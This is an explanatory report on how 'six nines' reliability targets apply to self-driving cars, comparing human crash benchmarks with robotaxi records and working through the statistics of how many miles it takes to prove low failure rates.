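# Six nines for self-driving cars: measuring failure rates, proving them and setting safety targets

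## What six nines means and who asks it of self-driving cars

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate, based on data from cameras and, in most designs, radar and laser sensors. Prototypes date from the 1980s, but services that carry paying passengers with nobody behind the wheel are much newer. People still disagree about how reliable such a car has to be. A recurring answer is 99.9999%, or "six nines".

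The expression comes from computing and telecommunications, where it describes the share of time a service is running. It has no clear meaning for driving until we specify the kind of failure (a scrape, an injury or a death) and the unit over which we count failures (a mile, an hour or a trip). Depending on these choices, 99.9999% can describe a car that crashes far more often than an average human driver or one that crashes a hundredth as often.

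### Driver assistance and driverless cars

SAE International, the engineering body whose terms most of the industry uses, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (anywhere a human could drive). The debate over nines mostly concerns the step from Level 2 to Level 4. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the human in the driver's seat must watch the road constantly and correct the software's mistakes. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, as private owners use it, is a Level 2 system, and Tesla (2026) reported nearly 1.5 million paying customers for it on its second-quarter earnings call. At Level 3 the human may look away but must take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over. The system drives within its operating domain (the roads, areas, speeds and weather its makers designed it for) and must bring the car to a safe stop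 if something goes wrong.

A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries paying passengers. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and had roughly 4,000 cars a month later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Waymo measures its experience in rider-only miles, which its safety page defines as miles driven without a human driver. The page gives a total of 271.3 million through June 2026. These miles can include driving with no rider aboard, and state data show that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla's robotaxi service is far smaller. By the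 July call, it had covered a little over 380,000 miles without a human supervisor in the car.

A target such as six nines is harder to meet for software that drives alone than for software supervised by a human. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles, and a supervising human catches 99 of every 100 errors. Together they crash once in a million miles. Without the human, the software would have to be 100 times more reliable to achieve the same crash rate.

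### Counting nines

The number of nines is a logarithm. If p is the failure rate, that is, the number of failures of one named kind divided by the number of units, then

number of nines = −log10(p).

One failure in ten gives one nine (90% success), one in a thousand gives three (99.9%), and one in a million gives six. Rates between powers of ten give fractional nines, so two failures per million units is 5.7 nines and five per million is 5.3. Cutting failures tenfold adds one nine, and halving them adds about 0.3.

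The logarithm is useful because percentages are hard to compare this close to 100%. 99.9998% and 99.9999% look nearly the same, but the first allows twice as many failures as the second. Accidentally dropping a nine, which happens in print more often than one might expect, raises the stated failure rate tenfold.

Human drivers in the United States reach 5.7 nines per mile, counting each police-reported crash as a failure. *Traffic Safety Facts 2022*, a compilation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, reports 5,930,496 such crashes over 3,196,191 million vehicle miles. That is 1.86 crashes per million miles, or one every 539,000 miles.

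Crashes can also be counted by the number of vehicles involved, so that a collision between two cars counts twice. For self-driving cars, this is usually the right method. NHTSA's *Passenger Vehicles* (2024) estimates that 10,528,849 vehicles were in police-reported crashes in 2022, an average of nearly 1.8 per crash. Dividing by the same mileage gives a crash involvement rate of 3.29 per million miles, or one every 304,000 miles, which is 5.5 nines. The country's 235 million licensed drivers average about 13,600 miles a year each, so at this rate the average driver would be in a police-reported crash about once every 22 years.

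A robotaxi company's record includes every collision its cars are in, regardless of who else was involved or who was to blame. The matching human benchmark is therefore the involvement rate, which counts crashed vehicles, and Waymo builds its benchmarks this way. Comparing a fleet's record with the lower figure of 1.86 makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is. That error is a quarter of a nine, as large as many of the differences people argue about.

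The number of nines depends more on the kind of failure counted than on whether crashes or vehicles are counted. Police recorded 1,664,598 non-fatal injury crashes in 2022, or 0.52 per million miles. That is 6.3 nines, so American drivers already exceed six nines per mile on this measure. Deaths were rarer still in 2022, at 1.33 per 100 million miles, or close to 7.9 nines. The death rate fell to 1.19 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), and to 1.10 in 2025, according to an early estimate by NHTSA (2026). NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which is almost exactly eight nines, though this is a projection for a single quarter. The involvement rate has hardly changed over the same period and was 3.32 per million miles in 2024.

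The crash figures above leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit that keeps its own accident statistics, includes them and puts the 2024 total at 13.1 million crashes involving 23.3 million vehicles, roughly double the police-reported count. On that basis the average American has a crash of some kind every 141,000 miles, and the human record drops to between 5.1 and 5.2 nines. The omission matters when comparing humans with robotaxis, because federal rules require the operators of automated cars to report any contact that causes property damage, including minor scrapes that two human drivers wouldn't bother to report.

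Human crash rates also depend on where people drive. The national average mixes empty interstates with crowded city streets, and a robotaxi drives mostly on city streets. The human benchmarks on Waymo's page cover surface streets in the company's own service areas and include a correction for unreported injuries. They range from 1.95 involvements in injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, a difference of about half a nine.

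### How the unit changes the count

Failure rates can also be stated per hour, per trip or per decision. Aviation engineers and some vehicle regulations state their targets per hour. A passenger might care most about the trip, and people who build machine learning systems often think in decisions, since a model's test score is the share of its decisions that are correct. As long as failures are rare, which they are here, the rate in another unit is approximately the rate per mile times the number of miles in that unit. An hour at 30 miles per hour covers 30 miles, so the hourly failure rate is 30 times the rate per mile, which is about 1.5 nines fewer. A ten-mile trip has ten times the failure rate of a single mile, or one nine fewer. If a driver makes 100 decisions in a mile, each decision carries a hundredth of the mile's risk, so counting by decisions adds two nines.

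The table applies these conversions to the American record for 2022. The speed, trip length and number of decisions are round numbers assumed for the arithmetic, not measurements.

| Failure | Per mile | Per hour at 30 mph | Per 10-mile trip | Per decision, at 100 a mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 5.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| Vehicle in a police-reported crash | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
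| Police-reported injury crash | 6.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Death | 7.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 9.9 |

The same population of drivers, in the same year, scores anywhere from four nines to almost ten. What six nines would require also depends on the unit. If a failure is involvement in a police-reported crash, six nines per mile means one crash in a million miles, about 3.3 times better than the average driver. Six nines per ten-mile trip means one in ten million miles, 33 times better. Six nines per hour at 30 miles per hour means one in 30 million miles, about a hundred times better. Six nines per decision, at 100 decisions a mile, means one every 10,000 miles, about 30 times the human crash rate, and no regulator would allow such a car on public roads.

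The *difference* in nines between two drivers, however, is the same in every unit, as long as both drivers are measured in the same one, because converting units shifts both counts equally. If a robotaxi has one tenth of the human crash rate, it is one nine better per mile, per hour and per trip. A claim that a car is "so many times safer than a human on these roads" therefore holds in any unit, while a count of nines on its own changes with the unit. Such comparisons still depend on a fair choice of which failures to count and which human benchmark to use.

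Internet companies also use the term six nines, but their uptime targets are a poor guide to how many nines a car needs. Six nines of uptime means that a service is unavailable for no more than a millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. This measure depends on how long each outage lasts, whereas a crash is over almost instantly. Someone who drives for an hour a day with software that has six nines of uptime would face about 1.3 seconds a year in which it was not working. Those seconds might come while the car waits at a red light or as it approaches a crosswalk at 30 miles per hour, when it would cover some 58 feet in that time. Either would reduce uptime by the same amount. Conversely, a robotaxi that freezes in the middle of a junction for ten minutes has terrible uptime, even if it has never crashed.

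From here on the unit is the mile unless another is named.

### What one in a million amounts to

At failure rates this low, one person may drive for decades without a failure, but a large fleet would still have them regularly. Alvarez (2026) reported in June, in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, that Waymo's cars cover more than 4 million miles a week. A fleet of that size with exactly six nines would have four failures a week, or a little over 200 a year. Average American drivers would have about 13 police-reported crashes a week over the same distance.

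Vehicles in the United States traveled some 3.3 trillion miles in 2024, so one failure per million miles would mean about 3.3 million failures a year. That is well below the almost 11 million vehicles now in police-reported crashes each year, but far above the annual death toll of fewer than 40,000. Six nines is therefore a demanding figure for crashes in general but far too lax for deaths, for which nobody proposes it.

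### Who uses the argument

Much of the current vocabulary comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he explained why self-driving had taken so long. Around 2014, a friend at what became Waymo gave him a drive around Palo Alto that seemed perfect, and he thought the product was close. He called the work between that demonstration and a product a "march of nines". Something that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He loosely recalled that the team got through two or three nines in his roughly five years at Tesla.

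Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work has a real basis. As engineers fix the common failures, the remaining ones are rarer and odder, so a fleet has to drive further to encounter them. Seeing ten failures that each occur once in a thousand miles takes about 10,000 miles of driving, compared with about ten million miles for failures that occur once in a million. Each nine therefore removes far fewer failures than the one before it but takes at least as much work. It is less clear that the amount of work stays constant. Karpathy offered the rule as an intuition from experience, without measurements, and it seems to hold only for a developer whose fleet or simulator grows about tenfold with each nine. He also did not specify what counted as a failure or the unit for the rate, so his remarks do not show how many nines Tesla had when he left or how many it still needed.

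Karpathy also did not say that six nines would be enough. He would consider the work finished when self-driving is so widespread that people no longer need a driver's license, and by that test he called self-driving cars "nowhere near done". Some of his reasons were unrelated to crash rates: the small number of cars, their cost, and the remote staff who help them when they get stuck. He said that he was guessing about the remote staff and knew nothing specific about how Waymo's system works.

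In the same conversation, Patel gave a figure for human drivers of one mistake every 400,000 miles "or every seven years". The mileage, which amounts to 5.6 nines, is reasonable because it falls between the two rates for police-reported crashes, 539,000 miles per crash and 304,000 per crashed vehicle. But seven years is too short for an ordinary driver to cover that distance. It would require driving 57,000 miles a year, about four times the American average, and an ordinary driver would need closer to 29 years.

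Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has set the highest number. On the July 2026 call, an analyst asked what milestone would lead the company to expand its robotaxi fleet faster, and suggested miles driven per incident. Musk answered that the march of nines was the only thing really constraining growth, and that "ideally, you want 99.999999% reliable", which is eight nines. In the transcript of the call, Tesla doesn't say what counts as a failure or what unit the figure applies to.

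The standard depends heavily on which failures Musk had in mind. If he meant involvement in police-reported crashes, eight nines is one per 100 million miles, about 330 times better than the average American driver. If he meant deaths, it is roughly what American drivers already achieve, and about 33,000 people would still die each year if every car in the country drove at that standard. His other remarks on the call suggest he wanted something much stricter than the deaths standard, closer to no failures at all than to any particular number of nines. He wanted to expand without harming anyone, and ideally without running over a pet, and he expected a single injury to make headlines around the world and prompt regulators to crack down on the company.

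Tesla's record at the time could not have settled the question under any interpretation. Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI, said on the same call that the robotaxis had driven their 380,000 unsupervised miles with zero "notable incidents", and that any reports concerned other road users hitting a stationary Tesla. Average human drivers would have only about 1.25 police-reported crashes over that distance. The count also depends on what Tesla considers "notable". If it leaves out collisions caused by others, it is not comparable with a human benchmark that includes them.

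A 2022 estimate, made to explain why self-driving cars lagged so far behind AI systems for text and images, measured reliability per decision. It assumed one death per 100 million miles and 100 decisions per mile, so a human driver makes ten billion decisions per death. That is ten nines, or 99.99999999%. The published figure has an eleventh nine, which would make human drivers ten times more reliable than the estimate's assumptions imply. Using the 2022 death rate instead gives 9.9 nines.

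The slip matters less than the assumed number of decisions per mile, which is arbitrary. At ten decisions per mile, the same death rate gives nine nines. A computer that chose its controls ten times a second would make 1,200 decisions per mile at 30 miles per hour, and would need eleven nines to match the human record. A more serious problem is that most bad decisions kill nobody. The driver brakes late and the car ahead pulls away, or somebody else swerves. If one bad decision in 10,000 ended in a death, human drivers would be making a bad one every million decisions, and their reliability per decision would be six nines rather than ten. Comparing deaths per decision with the error rate of an image classifier is therefore unfair, because every wrong answer counts against the classifier. The estimate's main point, that average performance on a test set reveals very little about events this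 rare, still holds.

*Human Drivers Avoid Crashes 99.999819% Of The Time*, an article on the car website Jalopnik, calculates the rate per mile. It divides 5,250,837 crashes by about 2.9 trillion miles, which gives one crash every 552,983 miles, or 5.7 nines. The division is correct and the result agrees with the 2022 figure, although the crash total that the article labels 2021 matches NHTSA's count for 2020. A few lines later, the article sets the bar for a self-driving car at 99.9982%, which omits a nine and raises the failure rate from 1.8 to 18 crashes per million miles. A car that only just met this bar would crash ten times as often as human drivers.

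The article also warns that someone whose miles were 99.9% crash-free would "spend 14.3 miles every year crashing". At the average American's mileage, that means about 14 crashes a year, which supports the article's case that three nines per mile is far too low. Its headline comparison needs one correction, however, because it counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. An autonomous fleet with one crash involvement every 400,000 miles would fall short of Jalopnik's figure but still do better than the average human driver, who has one every 304,000 miles.

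Once the failure and the unit are specified, six nines most naturally means that a driverless car should have no more than one police-reported crash per million miles. This target rounds the human benchmark up to the next whole nine, so meeting it would require a crash rate about a third of the average driver's. That is considerably less demanding than 99.9999% sounds, and the target doesn't specify how often those crashes may injure or kill.

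People who accept the arithmetic still disagree about the standard. Some think, as Karpathy did in 2025, that self-driving cars still have several nines to go. Others think the best robotaxis have already passed any sensible version of the test. Alvarez cites Waymo's 94% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and finds the case for letting the computer drive increasingly hard to dispute. Still others think an average failure rate is the wrong thing to ask about, because it cannot show whom a car puts at risk or whether its makers could have prevented the harm.

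## How many miles it takes to prove a low failure rate

A million miles without a crash doesn't prove that a car meets six nines per mile. If its true rate is one crash per million miles, it has a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. A car that crashes twice as often still has a 14% chance. To prove a low rate, a developer must drive far enough that luck is an implausible explanation for a good record, and that distance grows as the rate falls.

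### The Poisson model

The usual calculation treats crashes as a Poisson process, a standard model for events that occur at random and at a steady average rate. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of miles, the expected number of failures is pn, and the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = e^(−pn) × (pn)^k / k!

For k = 0 this reduces to e^(−pn), the probability of a clean record. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below p needs a record so good that a car with rate p would match it at most 5% of the time. With no failures, that means e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives

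n = −ln(0.05)/p = 2.996/p, or about 3/p.

Proving six nines therefore takes 3 million failure-free miles, and eight nines takes 300 million. The multiplier rises to 4.6 for 99% confidence and falls to 0.7 for 50%.

By the same rule, after n miles without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3/n. Even if Tesla's robotaxis had been in no crashes at all during their 380,000 unsupervised miles, the bound would be 7.9 crashes per million miles, more than twice the average American driver's involvement rate.

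A test that allows no failures also rejects many cars that meet the target. A car with half the target failure rate has only a 22% chance of finishing 3/p miles without a failure, and a car with a tenth of the target rate has a 74% chance. So a car needs nearly seven nines to have a good chance of proving six this way. A test can instead allow some failures over a longer distance. The table gives the distance needed to show six nines with 95% confidence for each number of failures.

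| Failures during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |
| 100 | 118 million |

The observed failure rate has to be far below the target when there are few failures, but only about 15% below when there are a hundred. The tester must fix the number of test miles in advance, because a company that checks its record every week and stops the first time it looks good enough will pass a bad car more than 5% of the time.

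The model assumes a constant failure rate, independent failures and representative miles. The rate can vary somewhat without breaking the model. If a car crashes more often at night than by day, its total crashes still follow a Poisson distribution with the average rate. Software updates are a bigger problem, because the miles before an update were driven by different software.

It is doubtful that failures are independent, because every car in a fleet runs the same software and one fault can cause several crashes in quick succession. If failures always came in pairs, the same number of failures would occur on half as many occasions, so the failure-free distance required would double to 6/p.

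The miles need to be representative because danger varies so much with place and time. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) covers passenger vehicles in the 50 most populous American urban areas. Per mile, these vehicles were in fatal crashes 6.2 times as often on weekend nights as on weekday days, and 2.3 times as often on surface streets as on freeways. Three million failure-free miles on freeways at midday would therefore show very little about how safely a car would drive in a city center on Saturday night.

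### The RAND study

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses this kind of calculation to estimate how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to prove anything about their rates of deaths, injuries and crashes. Its benchmarks were the 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At the time of the report, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

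They began with a car that never fails. They treated each mile as a separate trial with probability R = 1 − p of success, so the chance of n clean miles is R^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(R). When p is tiny, ln(R) is almost exactly −p, and the formula becomes the 3/p rule. For deaths,

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10^−8) = 275 million miles.

This is the least driving that could show, with 95% confidence, a death rate no higher than the human one.

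Measuring the rate takes much longer than putting a ceiling on it. If a fleet has x failures, random variation in the count is about √x, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly x − 1.96√x to x + 1.96√x. To pin the rate down to within 20%, 1.96/√x must equal 0.2, so x = (1.96/0.2)² = 96. At the human death rate, 96 deaths take

n = 96 / (1.09 × 10^−8) = 8.8 billion miles.

A developer who wanted this much precision would have to keep driving until about 96 people had died.

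Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to show that a car is *better* than human drivers. Write H for the human rate and suppose the car's true rate is 20% lower, at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The test succeeds if the upper confidence bound on the car's rate falls below H. The required distance is

n = 0.8H × (1.645 / 0.2H)² = 5 billion miles,

where 1.645 is the multiplier for a one-sided test at 95% confidence. At this distance the upper bound falls below H only if the car's luck is average or better, so half of all such tests would fail to detect the improvement. Statisticians describe this as 50% power, where power is the chance that a study of a given size detects a difference that exists. To raise the power to 80%, one adds 0.842 to the 1.645, and the distance grows to 11.3 billion miles.

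| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

To convert these distances into years, Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. The fleet would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about five centuries to drive 11 billion. They concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence, along with pilot studies and regulations designed to change as more is learned.

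The time estimates have become outdated faster than the mileage estimates. Waymo's fleet was covering 4 million miles a week by June 2026. At that rate, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months, but proving a 20% improvement in the death rate would still take 54 years. The argument about testing *before* release has hardly weakened, because Waymo built up most of its mileage by carrying the public.

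The RAND benchmarks wrongly use deaths per mile as the rate at which vehicles are in fatal crashes. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), a study by Waymo researchers, points out that these rates differ. In 2021 the United States had 1.37 deaths per 100 million miles but 1.96 vehicles in fatal crashes, which is 43% more. If the same ratio held in 2013, the correct failure-free distance would be about 190 million miles instead of 275 million, and the 11.3 billion would drop to about 8 billion. Even with this correction, both distances are far beyond any test program of 2016.

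### Why published estimates differ

Bryant Walker Smith made a similar calculation four years before RAND in *Driving at Perfection* (2012), a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Using a Poisson distribution, he found that Google's cars would need to drive more than 725,000 representative miles without incident to show with 99% confidence that they crash less often than conventional cars. For fatal crashes alone, they would need 300 million miles. At the time, they had reportedly driven about 200,000 miles with occasional human intervention and 1,000 miles with none.

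*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives the crash rates used in the calculation. In 2009, vehicles crashed once every 160,000 miles, counting unreported crashes, and were in a fatal crash once every 65 million miles. Multiplying each mileage by 4.6 gives Smith's two distances, apart from rounding. The first distance is so short because it includes even minor crashes.

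Smith's 300 million miles is close to RAND's 275 million partly by coincidence. He uses a stricter confidence level, which lengthens the distance by half, but he also correctly counts vehicles rather than deaths, which shortens it. At RAND's 95% confidence, his figure would be 195 million miles.

A much larger number comes from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) take the human death rate as one per million hours of driving. A million hours at 30 miles per hour is 30 million miles, which they give as the distance needed to show that a car is as safe as a human. They argue that society will accept machines as drivers only if the machines are a thousand times safer, at one death per billion hours, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles. They chose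 the factor of a thousand by judgment, inspired by airbags and aviation standards, and they compare the resulting rate to the chance that a wing detaches from an aircraft in mid-air.

They prove that a car driving for 1/p hours, where p is its failure rate per hour, has at least an e^(−2), or 14%, chance of finishing without a failure. (The actual value is close to e^(−1), or 37%.) A test of that length therefore often fails to distinguish a car that kills at rate p from one that never kills. So 30 million and 30 billion miles are too short for 95% confidence, and the 3/p rule raises them to 90 million and 90 billion. Americans together drive 90 billion miles in about ten days, but no company's fleet has come near that distance.

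The gap between 30 million miles and RAND's 275 million has two causes. Requiring 95% confidence accounts for a factor of three. The assumed human death rate accounts for another factor of three, since one death per million hours at 30 miles per hour is 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, three times the rate Kalra and Paddock used.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also object to mileage as evidence because a company could collect easy miles on empty roads. They conclude that developers should build cars around formal rules of safe driving, so that less of the proof depends on distance. Their objection applies equally to the shorter estimates, which all assume representative driving.

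### Large and small differences

The size of the improvement matters even more than the confidence level. If a car's rate is lower than the human rate H by a fraction A, the RAND formula for 80% power becomes

n = (1 − A)/A² × 6.18/H.

Halving a small improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed to prove it, because the improvement, A, is squared in the formula's denominator. Proving a 50% improvement in the death rate takes 1.1 billion miles, a 20% improvement 11 billion, and a 5% improvement 215 billion.

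For example, over a distance in which average human drivers would have ten crashes, a car that is 80% better would have about two. An average driver would have two or fewer only 0.3% of the time. A car that is 20% better would have about eight, but an average driver would have eight or fewer a third of the time, so that record would not prove the car is better.

The RAND formula is inaccurate for very large improvements because it approximates the Poisson distribution with a bell curve, which works poorly when few failures are likely. For a 90% lower death rate it gives 70 million miles, although even a car that never killed anyone would need 275 million. The distances that Scanlon and colleagues calculated for a hypothetical self-driving fleet do not have this problem. Their benchmark is American passenger vehicles on surface streets in 2022, and their test has 80% power. The test is two-sided,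 so it checks for a worse rate as well as a better one and needs slightly stronger evidence.

| Outcome | Fleet has 10% of the human rate | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 1.5 million miles | 2.5 million | 6.4 million | 28 million |
| Crash with any injury, corrected for underreporting | 3.5 million | 5.7 million | 15 million | 66 million |
| Serious-injury-or-worse crash | 56 million | 93 million | 240 million | 1.1 billion |
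| Fatal crash | 340 million | 560 million | 1.5 billion | 6.4 billion |

Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are more than enough for the first two rows, and enough to detect a halving of serious-injury-or-worse crashes. They fall short of every figure in the last row. Confirming reductions of around 80%, like those Waymo reports for injury crashes, takes only a few million miles.

Showing that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers can take just as long. If a fleet were in fatal crashes 25% *more* often than human drivers, it would take about 7.5 billion miles to establish the difference with the same power. If a regulator waited for statistical proof that a fleet was slightly deadlier than human drivers, many people would die in the meantime.

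The distance also depends on the claim being tested. Kalra and Paddock note that a test could check only whether self-driving cars are no more than slightly worse than human drivers, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. Suppose regulators would tolerate a death rate up to 20% above the human rate, and the car's rate is 20% below it. The gap the test must detect is then twice as wide, and the distance drops from 11.3 billion miles to 2.8 billion. Bayesian methods, which combine the driving record with earlier evidence, can shorten the distance further if that evidence is sound.

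### Why the human sample size hardly matters

When 271 million robotaxi miles are compared with trillions of human miles, the larger sample does no harm, and its exact size makes almost no difference. If a fleet has x crashes and the human sample has y, the relative uncertainty in the ratio of their rates is approximately √(1/x + 1/y), so the smaller count contributes most of the uncertainty.

Waymo illustrates this on its safety page with data from its first 71.1 million miles, in which its cars had 34 crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. The human benchmark came from 17.8 billion miles and about 29,000 crashed vehicles. In the formula, 1/34 is nearly a thousand times larger than 1/29,000, so an infinite human sample would have narrowed the interval by less than a tenth of a percent. Waymo repeated the comparison with hypothetical human samples that had the same crash rate but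 different sizes. The intervals were almost identical for any sample above 100 million miles, and the difference between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate remained statistically significant even with 10 million.

Fatal crashes in a single city are an exception. Scanlon and colleagues estimate San Francisco's 2022 rate at 39.5 per billion miles, based on only 34 vehicles in fatal crashes. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 55 because of chance alone.

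Choosing the right human benchmark is harder than making the sample large enough. The national death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, rose well above that by 2022, and then fell again. Adding human miles from the wrong year or the wrong roads would give a very precise rate, but not one that self-driving cars should be compared with.

### Deaths as a worked case

Waymo has now driven enough miles that what its record on deaths can prove depends on the benchmark. At 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, a rate between those of 2022 and 2024, we would expect about 3.4 deaths over 271.3 million miles. The chance of no deaths would be e^(−3.4), or 3.3%, so zero deaths would be significant in a one-sided test at 95% confidence, but one death would not, because the chance of one or none is 15%. At the 2025 rate of 1.10, the expected number is 3.0 and the chance of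 no deaths rises to 5.1%, so even zero deaths would not be significant.

It is also better to count vehicles in fatal crashes than deaths, and to count them only on the kinds of road where Waymo drives. Deaths per mile undercount how often a vehicle is in a fatal crash, and they fit the Poisson model poorly because one crash can kill several people. For surface streets, Scanlon and colleagues report 18.0 vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles nationally, 24.2 in Maricopa County (which contains Phoenix), 39.5 in San Francisco County and 23.5 in Los Angeles County. They give no rates for Austin or Atlanta, so the calculation below uses the national rate for those cities.

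| Area | Waymo's miles through June 2026 | Human rate per billion miles | Expected involvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 24.2 | 2.2 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 39.5 | 3.3 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 23.5 | 1.6 |
| Austin and Atlanta | 29.7 million | 18.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 271.3 million | | 7.6 |

The total of 7.6 is more than twice the figure from the national death rate, but it is probably too high. It applies the rate for San Francisco County's dense streets, the highest in the table, to miles driven across the much larger Bay Area. Using the national rate for all the Bay Area miles lowers the total to 5.8. The rates also date from 2022, when American roads were deadlier than in 2025.

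News reports describe at least three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo with no human driver. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*, a site written partly for attorneys, dates the first to January 19, 2025, in San Francisco. The second was in Tempe, near Phoenix, that September. According to Waymo's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), an empty Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another vehicle struck the motorcyclist, and its driver fled.

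*Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reported the third crash in August 2026. Another vehicle had hit a pedestrian and thrown the person into the path of an empty Waymo. The calculation excludes this crash because the mileage stops in June and does not include Dallas.

That leaves at least two involvements to compare with the benchmark. Nothing in the Tempe or Dallas reports suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but involvements are counted regardless of fault for both robotaxis and human drivers. The next table gives the probability that average human drivers would do as well as each possible record.

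| Benchmark | Expected | None | One or fewer | Two or fewer | Three or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National death rate | 3.4 | 3.3% | 15% | 34% | 56% |
| National rate for vehicles in fatal crashes, surface streets | 4.9 | 0.8% | 4.5% | 14% | 28% |
| Local rates, with the national rate for the Bay Area | 5.8 | 0.3% | 2.0% | 7.0% | 17% |
| Local rates throughout | 7.6 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.5% |

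Two involvements are significantly fewer than expected only with the highest benchmark, and with one more, even that difference would no longer be significant. At 95% confidence, a count of two over this distance is compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2. Against the 7.6 benchmark, that could mean a reduction of 97% or of only 5%. Against the national surface-street benchmark of 4.9, it could also mean a rate almost 50% higher than that of human drivers. The record so far favors Waymo but doesn't prove that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes.

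Waymo makes no such claim. It says on its safety page that it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatalities where it operates, so it does not report them as a separate category. It counts fatal crashes in its serious-injury-or-worse category and intends to add a separate comparison later.

The safer the cars are, the sooner that comparison can give a clear result. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 340 million miles around the end of October 2026, enough to confirm a 90% reduction in fatal crashes against the national benchmark. Confirming a 75% reduction would take until late 2027, and a 50% reduction until early 2032. These dates would be earlier if the fleet grew or if the comparison used the higher local benchmarks.

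## What earlier evidence adds and what a software change takes away

The distances in the previous section are based on the driving record alone. Before a car drives on public roads, its developer has evidence from simulation, test tracks and checks on the code, and counting that evidence can shorten the road test. But the developer keeps changing the software, so the miles already driven may not reflect the current version's failure rate.

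### Why testing alone falls short

Aviation engineers faced the same problem long before robotaxis. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Software that just met this target would fail about once every ten billion hours, so a single copy on test would take 1.14 million years, on average, to fail once. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would shorten that to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate.

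One of the two shortcuts they examined is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to six experimental programs, in which each fix cut the failure rate by a roughly constant factor. One program needed 23 fixes to reach the target, and the last bug was so rare that finding it would take 340,000 years. Extrapolation can predict how many bugs remain, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to find them.

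The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions failed independently. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

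Road targets are less strict than aviation's. At 30 miles per hour, the American road death rate in 2022 was about four per ten million hours, some 4,000 times the aviation figure. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for rates below one per ten million hours, so the term covers a car ten times safer than a human driver but not one that is only as safe.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

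t₀ / (t₀ + t).

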